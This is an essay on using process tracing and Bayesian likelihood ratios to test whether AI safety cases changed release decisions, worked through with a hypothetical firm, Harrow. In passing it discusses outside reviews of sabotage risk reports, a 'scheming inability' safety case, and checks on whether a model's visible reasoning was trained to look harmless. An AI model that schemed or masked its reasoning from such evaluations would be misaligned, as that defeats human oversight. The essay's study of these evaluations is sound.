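| Leaders fixed the launch date before the tests and never moved it | Shaping of the date | Fails a hoop test | The case did not change a date that stayed the same |
| Leaders fixed the launch date before the tests and never moved it | Justification | Passes a straw-in-the-wind test | The date may have been immovable, or the team may simply have finished a good case on time |
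| A manager lowered the filter's target after it scored 91%, with the comment "so we can keep April" | Justification | Passes a smoking-gun test | The comment ties the lower standard to the launch date |
| On 5 March leaders set every release condition, citing the test results, and changed none of them later | Common-source | Passes a smoking-gun test | The results explain the conditions, and nobody had yet written the case |
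| The release has a limit of 200 questions a day, which the team first calculated for the case | Shaping | Passes a smoking-gun test | The number is hard to explain unless somebody took it from the case |
| Reviewers rejected the case and Harrow called off the launch | Gating against justification | Gating passes a doubly decisive test | After a rejection, gating requires a halt and justification requires the launch to go ahead |

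The unchanged launch date appears twice because the same fact can test different accounts in different ways. It rules out that the safety case changed the date, but it only weakly supports the justification account and is no evidence about who got the model.

The two-week delay is strong evidence of influence, but it doesn't distinguish gating from shaping, because Harrow might eventually have released the model with the gap still open. To support gating, the researcher would need evidence of what leaders intended to do if the gap stayed open, such as a message telling the partner that they would cancel the deal unless engineers closed it.

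Smoking-gun evidence is scarce, so researchers often have to rely on weaker evidence. Mahoney notes that a false hypothesis might pass one straw-in-the-wind test by luck but is less likely to pass several. This works only if the tests are reasonably independent. For example, a press release, a blog post and a conference talk that all credit the safety case may have come from the same paragraph by one communications officer, in which case the three together are only slightly stronger evidence than one alone.

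### Storylines and confessions

Blatter thinks the language of tests misses part of how evidence works. He treats a smoking gun as an observation whose strength comes from its close connection to other observations in time and space. A smoking gun in Arizona doesn't help explain a death in Amsterdam, even if both occur in the same minute. He describes three kinds of observation that a full explanation should ideally include.

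A comprehensive storyline describes the whole process and the conditions around it, so that the researcher can identify the turning points. Harrow's storyline would include the commercial negotiations and the work on the filter as well as the safety case. Suppose the launch plan said "all customers" until 12 March and "verified businesses" from 13 March. The researcher would then know to study those two days closely. If negotiations with the partner changed direction in the same week, the researcher would also have a rival explanation for the change in the plan.

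The smoking gun comes from studying those days closely. At 11 a.m. on 12 March, a safety team member writes to the chief executive that the draft case has no answer to repeat accounts. At 3 p.m., the chief executive forwards that message to the head of sales and asks for a plan covering only verified customers. The forwarded message matters more than the four-hour gap because it shows how the concern passed from one person to the next. If the chief executive had asked for the plan that afternoon without mentioning the message, the timing would be suggestive, but a noon call from the partner could explain the request equally well.

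The storyline and the emails may not show why the chief executive cared. A confession, in Blatter's terms, is an explicit statement by someone involved about why they acted as they did, which can include how they saw the situation and what they expected to happen next. Blatter warns that people interviewed later tend to give their past behaviour a clearer purpose than it had. Statements made at the time can also be unreliable, because people use them to strengthen their position with others.

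What people say about a constraint is better evidence of its influence when they objected to it, though some critics would reject all such statements as evidence. *Teaching Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) has students work through a disagreement over Nina Tannenwald's research on why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since the Second World War. Tannenwald argues that a moral taboo restrained policymakers, and she draws partly on what they said. Nathaniel Beck replies that policymakers "tell stories we like" on some occasions and not on others, and that studying their stories is different from studying causes. But Tannenwald also found evidence of the taboo in the words of officials who objected to it, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate a rule that was getting in their way. By the same reasoning, a sales director's private complaint that the safety team delayed the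 release by two weeks is better evidence than a chief executive's public thanks to the team.

Confessions are especially useful when people act in anticipation, like engineers who improve a filter in February because they expect to defend it in March. The improvement comes before the review that prompted it, so Blatter starts the sequence with whatever created the expectation, such as an announcement in January that reviewers would be strict. Anticipation is harder to detect when the feared event never happens. If engineers fix every weakness in advance, reviewers have nothing to object to and approve the case in a single short meeting. The minutes alone would not show whether the review had prompted those fixes or was only a formality.

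### When two accounts can both be true

Collier's original tests assume that rival explanations exclude each other. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls mutually exclusive explanations "exceedingly rare" in social science. She reanalysed a well-known study of the Fashoda crisis, an 1898 confrontation between Britain and France over territory on the upper Nile. The same evidence could lead to new and sometimes contradictory conclusions once she accounted for how the explanations were related.

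Some explanations are mutually exclusive. If reviewers had rejected Harrow's case, the company would either have released the model as planned or not, so gating and justification cannot both be true of that choice. Other explanations are coincident, meaning they contribute to the outcome independently. Perhaps Harrow's leaders added the filter because of the test results and excluded anonymous users because of the safety case. The common-source account would then be right about the filter and the shaping account right about access, so proving one would not disprove the other.

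Zaks also describes congruent explanations, where the causes work together. Suppose the biology results alarmed Harrow's leaders, and the safety case then showed them that anonymous accounts were the weak point. They learned of the gap only through the case, and they would have ignored it without the results. A message from the chief executive saying "the biology numbers scared me" fits the common-source account, but it shouldn't count against shaping. The common-source account also claims that the case itself changed nothing, and the message is no evidence for that. A decision to exclude anonymous users, made before anyone had noticed the problem with repeat accounts, would be much better evidence that the case changed nothing.

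Rohlfing (2014) raises a related objection to the doubly decisive test, which is usually taken to eliminate the rivals of a hypothesis that passes. Rohlfing calls this reading misleading because it confuses a unique prediction, which follows from only one hypothesis, with a prediction that contradicts a rival, so that the two cannot both be right. Suppose only the shaping account predicts an email in which the chief executive restricts access because of a gap in the safety case. Finding the email confirms that the case shaped access, but it does not count against the claim that a commercial deal fixed the launch date, because the email could exist even if that claim were true.

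The cancelled launch is different because it contradicts the justification account, under which Harrow would have gone ahead after a rejection. But it doesn't eliminate the shaping account, since leaders might have planned to return with a narrower release whether or not reviewers ever accepted the case. A researcher should therefore name the rival account and the specific claim that the evidence contradicts before calling any test doubly decisive.

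### Why write the predictions down first?

The way a researcher classifies evidence depends on assumptions, which the researcher can adjust after seeing the evidence, often without noticing. For example, a researcher might find that Harrow's chief executive first opened the safety case an hour after approving the release. Someone who already believes the gating account can reply that the chief executive must have been briefed. If the chief executive had opened the file an hour before the approval, the same person would have counted that as a passed hoop test. The chief executive may in fact have been briefed, but a test that the hypothesis passes either way can't show whether the hypothesis is true.

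Writing the predictions down beforehand forces the researcher to decide what will count as failure. For the receipt link, the researcher might write that some version of the reasoning reached the chief executive before the first commitment to release, and that calendars, briefing notes and file logs should show it. The researcher might add that the gating account fails if a reasonably complete set of those records shows no contact, and should also note what the other accounts predict about the same records.

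Researchers who work on one account at a time can also give it too much credit. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide for evaluators, repeats Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel's warning about researchers who begin with a favourite hypothesis and turn to others only to explain facts that don't fit it. They then credit the favourite with everything it can explain, including facts that a rival explains just as well. TASO advises being equally tough on every hypothesis, which doesn't require spending equal time on each. If Harrow's safety team began work only after the model was on sale, a researcher can quickly dismiss the simplest gating account.

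Researchers who make predictions in advance should still be open to unexpected evidence. Mahoney compares this to a detective stumbling on a clue that suggests a new theory. For example, a researcher might discover that Harrow's insurer had demanded a safety case before it would cover the launch, though none of the four accounts includes an insurer. The sensible next step is to add and date the new explanation, work out what else it implies, such as a draft policy or a change in the premium, and look for those things. Collier notes that Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman have since given a formal defence of moving back and forth between evidence and hypotheses in this way.

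A dated record also helps readers. Collier complains that researchers may overstate how neatly their findings fit what they knew at the start, which makes the real starting point hard to recover. Anyone who studies a famous AI release will already have read the news coverage, but they can still write down what they expect to find in the internal documents before opening them.

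## How much should each piece of evidence count?

The four process-tracing tests sort evidence into kinds, but a researcher studying a real release usually has several findings of different strengths and must reach one judgment from all of them. One way to combine them is Bayes' rule, a theorem about revising beliefs in light of new evidence. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) explains how to apply it to a single case.

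The calculation compares two hypotheses at a time. The researcher starts with the prior odds, which express how likely one hypothesis is relative to the other before the new evidence comes in. For each item of evidence, the researcher then estimates a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the item would be if the first hypothesis were true, divided by how probable it would be if the rival were true. If the items are independent, multiplying everything together gives the posterior odds:

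posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for item 1 × ratio for item 2 × …

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, a higher ratio favours the first hypothesis, and a lower one favours the rival. To estimate how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, Fairfield and Charman suggest imagining a world in which that hypothesis is true and asking how surprising the evidence would be. Evidence that fits a hypothesis well still counts against it if it fits the rival even better.

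### Harrow's release in numbers

Suppose a researcher is comparing the gating and justification accounts of Harrow's release. In this version of the story, Harrow has no rule about when the team must finish a safety case. Because Harrow usually keeps to launch dates set long in advance, the researcher gives gating a prior probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. The researcher then finds three pieces of evidence.

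| Evidence | Probability if gating is true | Probability if justification is true | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case has a date before the approval | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| Minutes show that leaders held the release until a safeguard named in the case worked | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 |
| A public statement credits the case | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 |

The three ratios multiply to about 16.8. Multiplying that by the prior odds of 1 to 3 gives posterior odds of about 5.6 to 1, so the probability of gating rises from 25% to about 85%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the minutes. Without the public statement, the probability would still be 84%.

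The 85% assumes that either gating or justification must be true. Fairfield and Charman warn against testing a hypothesis only against the vague possibility that it is false, because it could be false in many ways. A suspect's glove found at a murder scene is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other candidate is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other candidate is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it.

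For Harrow, the shaping account is the missing candidate, and it predicts the same minutes as gating. Suppose the researcher gives gating and shaping a prior of 20% each and justification 60%, and judges each of the three items to be as probable under shaping as under gating. Gating is still 5.6 times as likely as justification, but gating and shaping now each have a probability of only 46%.

### The four tests as likelihood ratios

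The table below uses the same numbers to show how much each named test counts as evidence. Each row starts again from a 25% probability of gating and updates it on one finding alone. The last row is an extra example in which reviewers have rejected the case, and the researcher expects a cancellation with probability 0.95 under gating and 0.02 under justification.

| What the researcher looks for | Kind of test | Ratio and new probability if found | Ratio and new probability if the opposite is found |
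|---|---|---|---|
| Case dated before approval | Hoop | 1.6, so 35% | 0.13, so 4% |
| Minutes showing the hold | Smoking gun | 10, so 77% | 0.72, so 19% |
| Public statement crediting the case | Straw in the wind | 1.06, so 26% | 0.67, so 18% |
| Cancellation after a rejection | Doubly decisive | 48, so 94% | 0.05, so 2% |

A hoop test has an extreme likelihood ratio when the hypothesis fails and a moderate one when it passes. A smoking-gun test is the reverse. The gating hypothesis still has a 4% chance of being true after failing the hoop test, because the date on the file could be wrong or leaders could have worked from a draft. Fairfield and Charman consider these categories unnecessary because evidence differs only in degree.

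The researcher would learn slightly more from Harrow's silence than from a public statement praising its safety work, because companies would nearly always praise their own safety work whether or not the safety case influenced the release decision.

### Who chose the evidence?

Suppose the researcher now learns that Harrow selected which minutes to release. The content of the minutes hasn't changed, but the probability of seeing them under justification rises from 0.03 to, say, 0.15. The ratio for the minutes drops from 10 to 2, the combined ratio drops from 16.8 to about 3.4, and the probability of gating falls from 85% to about 53%.

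A simple model shows how selection could have this effect. Suppose that under justification, where nobody held the release for the safeguard, the minutes of any one meeting have a 3% chance of containing a passage that reads as if somebody did. If Harrow can search the minutes of five meetings and publish the most flattering page, it has about a 14% chance of finding at least one such passage, and with six meetings about 17%. Under gating, a real hold is a single event, so searching more minutes doesn't make it more likely to have happened. The researcher should therefore treat the evidence as "Harrow chose to release minutes that show a hold" and ask how probable that choice would be on each account.

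Fairfield and Charman recommend the same approach to anything people say. In their example, a president's adviser tells an interviewer that Congress agreed to a pension reform after the president appealed to the public. The adviser might well say the same thing if the chief of staff had actually bribed members of Congress. The researcher has learned only that the adviser said this, and must judge how likely the adviser was to say it if each explanation were true.

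Evidence against a company's interest is usually worth more than evidence in its favour. Suppose Harrow admits in a court filing that its leaders fixed every part of the release before the safety team started work. Companies rarely volunteer such admissions, so the researcher might put the chance of this one at only 4% under justification. Under gating, the admission would be false as well as damaging, so the chance might be 0.1%. The admission is unlikely either way, but it is 40 times as likely under justification.

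Researchers need to work out what the company's interest was when it made a statement. "Our safety reviewers delayed the launch" is a convenient thing to tell a customer who is threatening to sue over late delivery, even though it sounds like a damaging admission. The minutes in the worked example also make Harrow look good, so it matters a great deal who picked them.

### Counting one source twice

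The researcher can multiply ratios only if each one is estimated given the evidence already counted. Suppose the researcher finds a blog post and an interview with Harrow's chief executive, both describing the hold, and gives each a ratio of 10 because that was the ratio for the minutes. The probability of gating then rises from 85% to 99.8%. But if the blogger and the chief executive both relied on the minutes, their accounts would almost certainly match the minutes under either hypothesis, so each should have a ratio close to 1.

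Fairfield and Charman point out that later evidence can make earlier evidence count for less in this way. An informant interviewed in December may have got the story from a newspaper article published in May. After hearing the informant, a researcher should be less surprised to find the article, so the article adds less. Using different kinds of source helps but doesn't guarantee independence. TASO's *Process Tracing* warns that relying mostly on one source can also hide how somebody selected the data.

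Even the worked example counts some evidence twice. If leaders held the release for a safeguard named in the case, at least a draft of the case probably existed before they approved the release. So once the researcher has counted the minutes as evidence, the date on the file is less informative than its ratio of 1.6 suggests. If the date adds nothing, the probability of gating is 78% rather than 85%. When the researcher can't estimate the overlap, it is safest to treat closely related findings as one item.

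### When does a missing document count?

Researchers can also use likelihood ratios to work out how much an unsuccessful search should count. Suppose the chance that somebody at Harrow wrote a paper comparing delay, narrower access and cancellation is 80% under gating and 10% under justification. If the researcher can search nearly all the files and would find 90% of such papers, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of about 0.31, and the probability of gating drops from 25% to 9%. If the researcher can search so few files that they would find only 10% of such papers, the ratio is 0.93 and the probability drops only to 24%.

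TASO's guide compares the first situation to feeling for change in your pocket. If you feel nothing, there is probably no change there. The guide also distinguishes evidence that contradicts an explanation from evidence that is unavailable. Unavailable evidence doesn't refute the explanation, but it limits how confident anyone can become in it.

People also decide what to write down. In *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data*, Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte (2021) advise researchers to first work out how the people involved decide whether to leave traces of their actions and motives. If Harrow's lawyers had told everyone years earlier to discuss launches by phone, a lack of emails would be equally likely under every explanation. If leaders stopped writing things down only for this model, a few days after the safety team raised an objection, the gap might be evidence. An investigator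 would still need to estimate its likelihood ratio, because leaders who feared a leak could have done the same while taking the objection seriously.

### Should researchers publish the numbers?

Nobody measured the 0.30 and 0.03 in the Harrow example. Fairfield and Charman accept that such figures involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness", but they think explicit numbers are still useful for training intuition and finding exactly where researchers disagree. Someone who believes Harrow's release was probably gated and someone who thinks it was a toss-up could end up arguing about the company's character. If they wrote down their numbers, they might discover that they disagree only about whether Harrow selected the minutes.

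Fairfield and Charman tried this on Fairfield's own explanation of a 2005 tax reform in Chile, comparing it with three rivals using six observations. They also prefer a logarithmic scale, measured in decibels like sound, on which a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. They suggest treating about 30 decibels of evidence as decisive. Harrow's three items add up to about 12 decibels, and the public statement accounts for only a quarter of a decibel of that. The statistician I. J. Good thought people could not reliably judge differences smaller than one decibel, so a researcher could reasonably ignore the statement.

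Sherry Zaks, whose work on rival explanations raised doubts about treating them as mutually exclusive, is much less convinced. She argues in *Updating Bayesian(s)* (Zaks, 2020) that Bayesian process tracing currently introduces more bias than it corrects, and asks whether it is worth learning. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) view the method far more favourably. They reply in *Understanding Bayesianism* that causes can work together without making it unusable, because the researcher can treat each combination as a separate hypothesis. For Harrow, the hypotheses would be "the contract alone set the terms", "the safety case alone set the terms" and "the contract set the date while the safety case determined who got access", and only one could be true.

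Zaks (2022) tested this advice in *Return to the Scene of the Crime* on an imaginary murder with two suspects, Adam and Bertrand. The evidence was a sighting of Adam's car near the scene, a restaurant receipt placing Bertrand elsewhere, and a voicemail in which Bertrand asked the victim to bring some papers to a nearby office. She gave equal priors to three hypotheses: Adam acted alone, Bertrand acted alone, or Bertrand lured the victim to Adam. The calculation gave a 92% probability that the two men had conspired, although no evidence connected them to each other or directly to the killing.

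Zaks is right to find this alarming, but much of the 92% comes from the prior assumption that a conspiracy was as likely as either man acting alone. If the conspiracy had a prior of 5% and the other two hypotheses split the rest equally, the same evidence would raise it to about 56%. Writing down the prior makes this easy to check. Zaks doubts that peer reviewers would catch such errors, since most reviewers of applied research know the subject better than the method.

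She also objects that how likely a piece of evidence is often depends on other facts. Bertrand's receipt, for example, is more likely if he planned the murder and lent someone his card to create an alibi. Breaking the estimate into steps partly answers this objection. The researcher might reach 0.30 for Harrow's minutes by supposing a 50% chance that the safeguard failed at first and a 60% chance that the minute-taker recorded the resulting hold. Each step is still a guess, but someone who knows how Harrow keeps its minutes can correct the second one.

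*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how outside reviewers used likelihood reasoning to judge whether the test results supported the claim that the model lacked certain abilities. The reviewers sorted the evidence into five verbal categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, and gave no point estimates in the main text because they considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective and the evidence overlapping. For instance, nine of the eleven situational awareness tasks required the model to realise that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers did not count them as eleven independent results. More precise arithmetic would not have settled their main disagreements with the safety case, which were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use. The two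 reviewers who did the exercise found it valuable for making them examine the evidence from several angles, but did not find its outputs directly useful.

### Reporting a range

A single figure such as 85% doesn't show how much it depends on a few guesses. Fairfield and Charman suggest starting from several priors, or publishing only the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own priors. In their Chilean example they also varied the ratios. For Harrow, the two numbers most open to dispute are the prior and the ratio for the minutes. The table below varies both and keeps the other two ratios fixed.

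| Prior probability of gating | Minutes ratio of 2 | Minutes ratio of 5 | Minutes ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 48% | 65% |
| 25% | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| 50% | 77% | 89% | 94% |

The evidence makes gating more likely in every cell, but a sceptical reader who suspects that Harrow selected the minutes can still reasonably think that justification is the better explanation. The researcher could report that the evidence favours gating over justification by between 3 to 1 and 17 to 1, and that the range is wide mostly because it is unclear how Harrow chose which minutes to release. Reporting this is more useful than reporting 85%, because the next researcher will know what to find out. If the ratios are too speculative even for a range, verbal grades like those the DeepMind reviewers used are a sensible alternative, as long as the researcher still considers how probable each item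 would be under the rival account.

None of these probabilities measures how large an influence was. A researcher could be 95% sure that a safety case changed a release even if it only moved the launch by a day. TASO describes a study by Delahais and Lacouette-Fougère (2019) of whether eight official evaluations had changed French government policy. The researchers asked how intense each evaluation's contribution was, as well as whether it was possible and probable, to avoid overstating real but marginal effects.

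## Which documents show what was known and decided, and who can obtain them?

A likelihood ratio for Harrow's minutes means nothing until somebody has found the minutes, established that they are genuine and worked out what they omit. Most of the records that could settle how a company reached a release decision never leave the company. Outsiders who know which records a developer normally keeps can still ask for the right ones and notice when an expected one is missing.

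### What each kind of record can show

| Record | What it can show | How to check its date and origin | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test logs | What evaluators knew about the model, and when | Compare the log with records of computer use and with the version number of the model | It may leave out abandoned runs or cover an earlier version of the model |
| Drafts and edit histories | When a claim, target or gap first appeared in the safety case | Ask for the original file with its history, not a PDF | Authors may write elsewhere and paste in finished text, and a copied file usually starts a new history |
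| Reviewers' comments and replies | Whether anyone challenged the case, and what the authors changed | Match each comment to the draft it quotes | An author can close a comment without fixing the problem |
| Minutes | Which options leaders discussed and what reasons they gave | Compare them with calendars and the note-taker's own notes | The meeting may have ratified an earlier decision, or the note-taker may have smoothed over a dispute |
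| Signed approvals | Who accepted the release, and on what conditions | Check the signing service's log | People sign documents they haven't read |
| Launch schedules | When the company committed to a date, and how firmly | Compare them with partners' copies and with bookings | An early date may be a placeholder |
| Safeguard change records | When engineers set a limit or filter, and whether it was on at release | Check the log of the system that installs software changes | Engineers may have made the change for ordinary technical reasons |
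| Messages between staff | How a concern reached someone with authority, and how that person reacted | Compare the sender's and recipient's copies | People joke, complain and bargain in messages, and they settle some things by phone |

A summary can hide a disagreement that the underlying record would show. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) contains an example. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access to unpublished material for this review. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, based mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

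According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), three people at first said the model was likely to get there within three months with better tools, and two thought it already could. After Anthropic contacted these five, four changed their answers, and the fifth never directly answered the question. METR considered the published summary inaccurate. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

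Someone studying that release would want the original answers, the date of each follow-up and the exact wording executives saw. If the executives saw only "none of the participants", they may not have known that five people had initially disagreed.

Records are more informative when compared with each other. The edit history of Harrow's safety case might show only that somebody lowered the filter's target on 11 March, which could be a correction the team had planned for weeks. The change looks much more suspicious if the test log shows that the filter missed the old target on the afternoon of 10 March.

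The most useful documents to read alongside the minutes are the papers that members received before the meeting. The papers show what leaders could have read, and the time they were sent shows how long leaders had to read them. If Harrow's staff sent out a 90-page safety case at nine in the evening for a meeting at nine the next morning, few members can have studied the argument. Members may still have relied on a good briefing, so the briefing is the next thing to look for.

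Launch schedules attract less attention than safety documents, and people probably write them with less thought for how they will look later. Harrow's schedule might list a safety review on 24 March, a launch on 2 April and no backup date in case the review went badly. Bookings for advertising, computing capacity and extra support staff show how expensive a delay would have been. A booking that Harrow could cancel until the day after the review would suggest that somebody took the review seriously.

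### How to check a date

The date at the top of a memo is only the author's claim. A file's "last modified" date is not much more reliable, because copying or converting the file can change it. In Git, a system for tracking changes to software, the person making a change can set its date to anything. The server's record of when the change arrived is harder to alter, particularly if somebody else runs the server. An email is easier to check than a memo because at least two people have a copy.

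A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file, and changing a single comma produces a different code. Two people can compare hashes to confirm that they have identical files. A hash can also show that a file already existed when somebody recorded the hash, but not when somebody wrote the file.

A developer could use a hash to prove the order of events without publishing anything confidential. Just before Harrow's leaders first discuss the release, the company could send an outside auditor a hash of the current draft of the safety case. If Harrow later showed that draft to an investigator, the investigator could check it against the hash to confirm that it was the same text. This would establish that the draft existed before the discussion, but somebody would still have to show that the leaders read it.

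### Files written for later readers

Some files are written mainly for a court, a regulator or a journalist to find. Ordinary working papers contain project nicknames, open questions and tasks for particular people, and they leave out what colleagues already know. Someone writing for outsiders is more likely to explain who everybody is, define words that the supposed readers use every day and answer every objection. The file may also list alternatives that nobody could have chosen, or exist in a single polished version when similar documents at the company went through ten.

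Knowledge that the author couldn't have had at the time is much stronger evidence than style. If a Harrow memo dated 20 March uses a product name that the marketing team chose on 28 March, somebody wrote or edited the memo after 20 March.

It also helps to find out what happened to the file. A memo that people used will usually have led to replies, meetings or changes in other documents. Suppose Harrow has a four-page "decision rationale" that went to the company's lawyers and then into a folder. Even if the document is accurate, it did not inform the approval if nobody who approved the release opened it or heard its contents before 2 April.

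Careful companies routinely write for later readers, so these signs don't prove bad faith. Anthropic's Risk Reports, for example, have to serve both the executives who approve them and the public. Fear of later readers can also make a record look worse than the decision was. A note-taker who expects a lawsuit may write "the committee discussed safety" after the committee argued for an hour about whether to cancel the launch.

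### What Anthropic's policy requires in writing

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 8 July 2026, gives outsiders a fairly detailed idea of which records the company should have.

| Record | When Anthropic produces it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report | Every three to six months, whatever the release schedule | Executives, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and at least 200 employees see the full text, and the public sees a redacted version |
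| Analysis of a newly released model | When it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has publicly analysed | The public |
| Analysis of a model in internal use | Within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has publicly analysed | The public |
| Internal feedback on a Risk Report | Before executives approve the report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, then the board and the Trust |
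| Notice of each redaction, usually with a brief reason | With the public version of the report | The public |
| Findings on alleged breaches of the policy | After investigating a staff report | The board, through quarterly updates |
| List of changes to the policy | By the day the new version takes effect | The public |

Most of these records are produced on a schedule or after an internal event. Only the analysis of a newly released model accompanies a particular release, and the policy requires Anthropic to publish that analysis but not to show that anyone used it in deciding whether to release the model.

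Before Anthropic rewrote its rules in February 2026, they connected the paperwork more closely to the release decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how the earlier rules worked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The Trust then received the release decision and the safeguards report behind it before Anthropic went ahead. Someone investigating a 2025 release can therefore ask for a file about that model. For a release in late 2026, the reasoning may be spread across a periodic report, a system card and any other documents the executives read.

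The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties should produce two more sets of records. The officer approves relevant release decisions based on the risk assessments and reviews major contracts, including partnerships to deploy a model, for consistency with the policy. If Harrow required the same contract review, its January deal with the commercial partner would have gone through it, and the records would show what the company had promised before the safety team wrote anything.

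Sharing the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees makes it harder to rewrite the report quietly later and gives a future investigator more people to ask. Until July, Anthropic promised in its policy to share the unredacted report with all staff who had regular clearance. It narrowed the group because some material was too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely.

Outside reviewers usually comment after executives have approved a report, so their criticism is more likely to influence the next decision than the one the report covers. Anthropic sends these reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust do theirs.

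The policy requires outside review in only two situations. The first is when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report's redactions would stop a reader from judging the risk. The second is when the Trust asks for a review, a power it gained in April 2026. The blogger Zvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power for the August 2026 report.

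Anthropic's policy does not require anyone to record which alternatives leaders considered, when they first committed to a launch date, or what they would have done if the assessment had gone badly. It also sets no minimum period for keeping drafts, feedback or approvals. Anthropic could therefore follow every rule in the policy and still be unable to show an investigator whether a Risk Report had changed a release.

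### What METR saw that the public did not

METR has seen more of the reasoning behind Anthropic's reports than most outsiders. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, sample data from its tests and a draft critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing team. It also shared the internal evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of the company's danger thresholds. That evidence, which the public has not seen, is the closest thing in the review to a decision record.

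METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model's visible reasoning to look harmless. Anthropic first replied that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR published its questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

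Even a cooperating company can evidently be wrong about its own recent history. An investigator who stopped at Anthropic's first written answer, the best available source, would have recorded a mistake as fact.

For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. The hidden material had little effect on METR's conclusions. This is reassuring about the level of risk, but METR was not looking for signs of when or why leaders decided to release the model, and a passage that is irrelevant to the level of risk could still be important evidence about that decision.

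None of these reviews covers whether a report changed a release decision. METR grades each major claim on whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether the reasoning was rigorous and whether METR agrees. The timing of the reviews would also make them poor evidence of influence. METR started its official review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report on 11 February 2026, after the model's release, and its review of the section on automated research on 6 March.

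The delay also affected what METR could conclude. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only after considering evidence from after the release, including months of public use without credible reports of such automation. METR says it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. The executives who approved the release could not have known how those months would go, so METR's agreement is weak evidence that the written case justified the decision at the time.

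The reviews show that outside criticism changed the reports. An earlier version of the pilot review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. After Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. These are good examples of comments and replies that an outsider can trace, but they show influence on a document rather than on a release.

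They can also mislead anyone who downloads a report months later. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report and expected Anthropic to update the public one to resemble the later draft. For the section on automated research, METR (2026) recommends its original review because that review covers the report as METR first received it. A researcher who wants to know what executives read needs the version that existed before the release, without later improvements.

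METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement for all three reviews. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication of the two 2026 reviews. It did not use the veto, but METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Access has since improved somewhat. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier work of this kind.

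### Which rules applied on the day?

To check whether a company adjusted its standard to suit the release, a researcher needs the version of its safety framework that was in force when leaders made the release decision, along with the versions before and after it. Developers' explanations of their revisions are a poor substitute for these texts.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much those explanations leave out. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with anything they had published about their changes, and stored a hash of every file. Fourteen of the files came from the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. Zhu then split the frameworks into individual commitments and traced them through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn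 that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

Usually they would not. In the eight pairs where the developer had published an explanation, the explanation failed this test for 252 of 392 material changes (64%). For 134 of those, it at least named the commitment or the kind of commitment involved. It contained no hint of the other 118, which were 30% of all material changes. The remaining four pairs were all from xAI, which had published no explanation of its revisions.

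Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers failed to identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined a danger threshold partly by AI progress at about twice the 2020–2024 rate. It replaced this with progress faster than "historical rates", which is much harder to measure, but its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

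Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, a better record than any other developer in the study. It did not publish one for its largest revision, in February 2026, and its explanation of that revision omitted 58 of the 86 material changes. Nine times, developers replaced a file without giving it a new version number, and two of those replacements materially changed a commitment. A researcher who cites a framework by version number may therefore also need to specify which file with that number they used.

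The percentages are less certain than they look. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and ran the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change, though their overall rates were similar. Zhu also makes no claim about motive, and people who write changelogs may simply be more interested in what they added.

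To show that a release prompted an unannounced change, a researcher needs dates that fit, as they might for Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard in May 2025, and internal messages or drafts that connect the edit to the launch. The lack of an announcement is not evidence of that connection, but someone who relies on the changelog may never learn of the edit.

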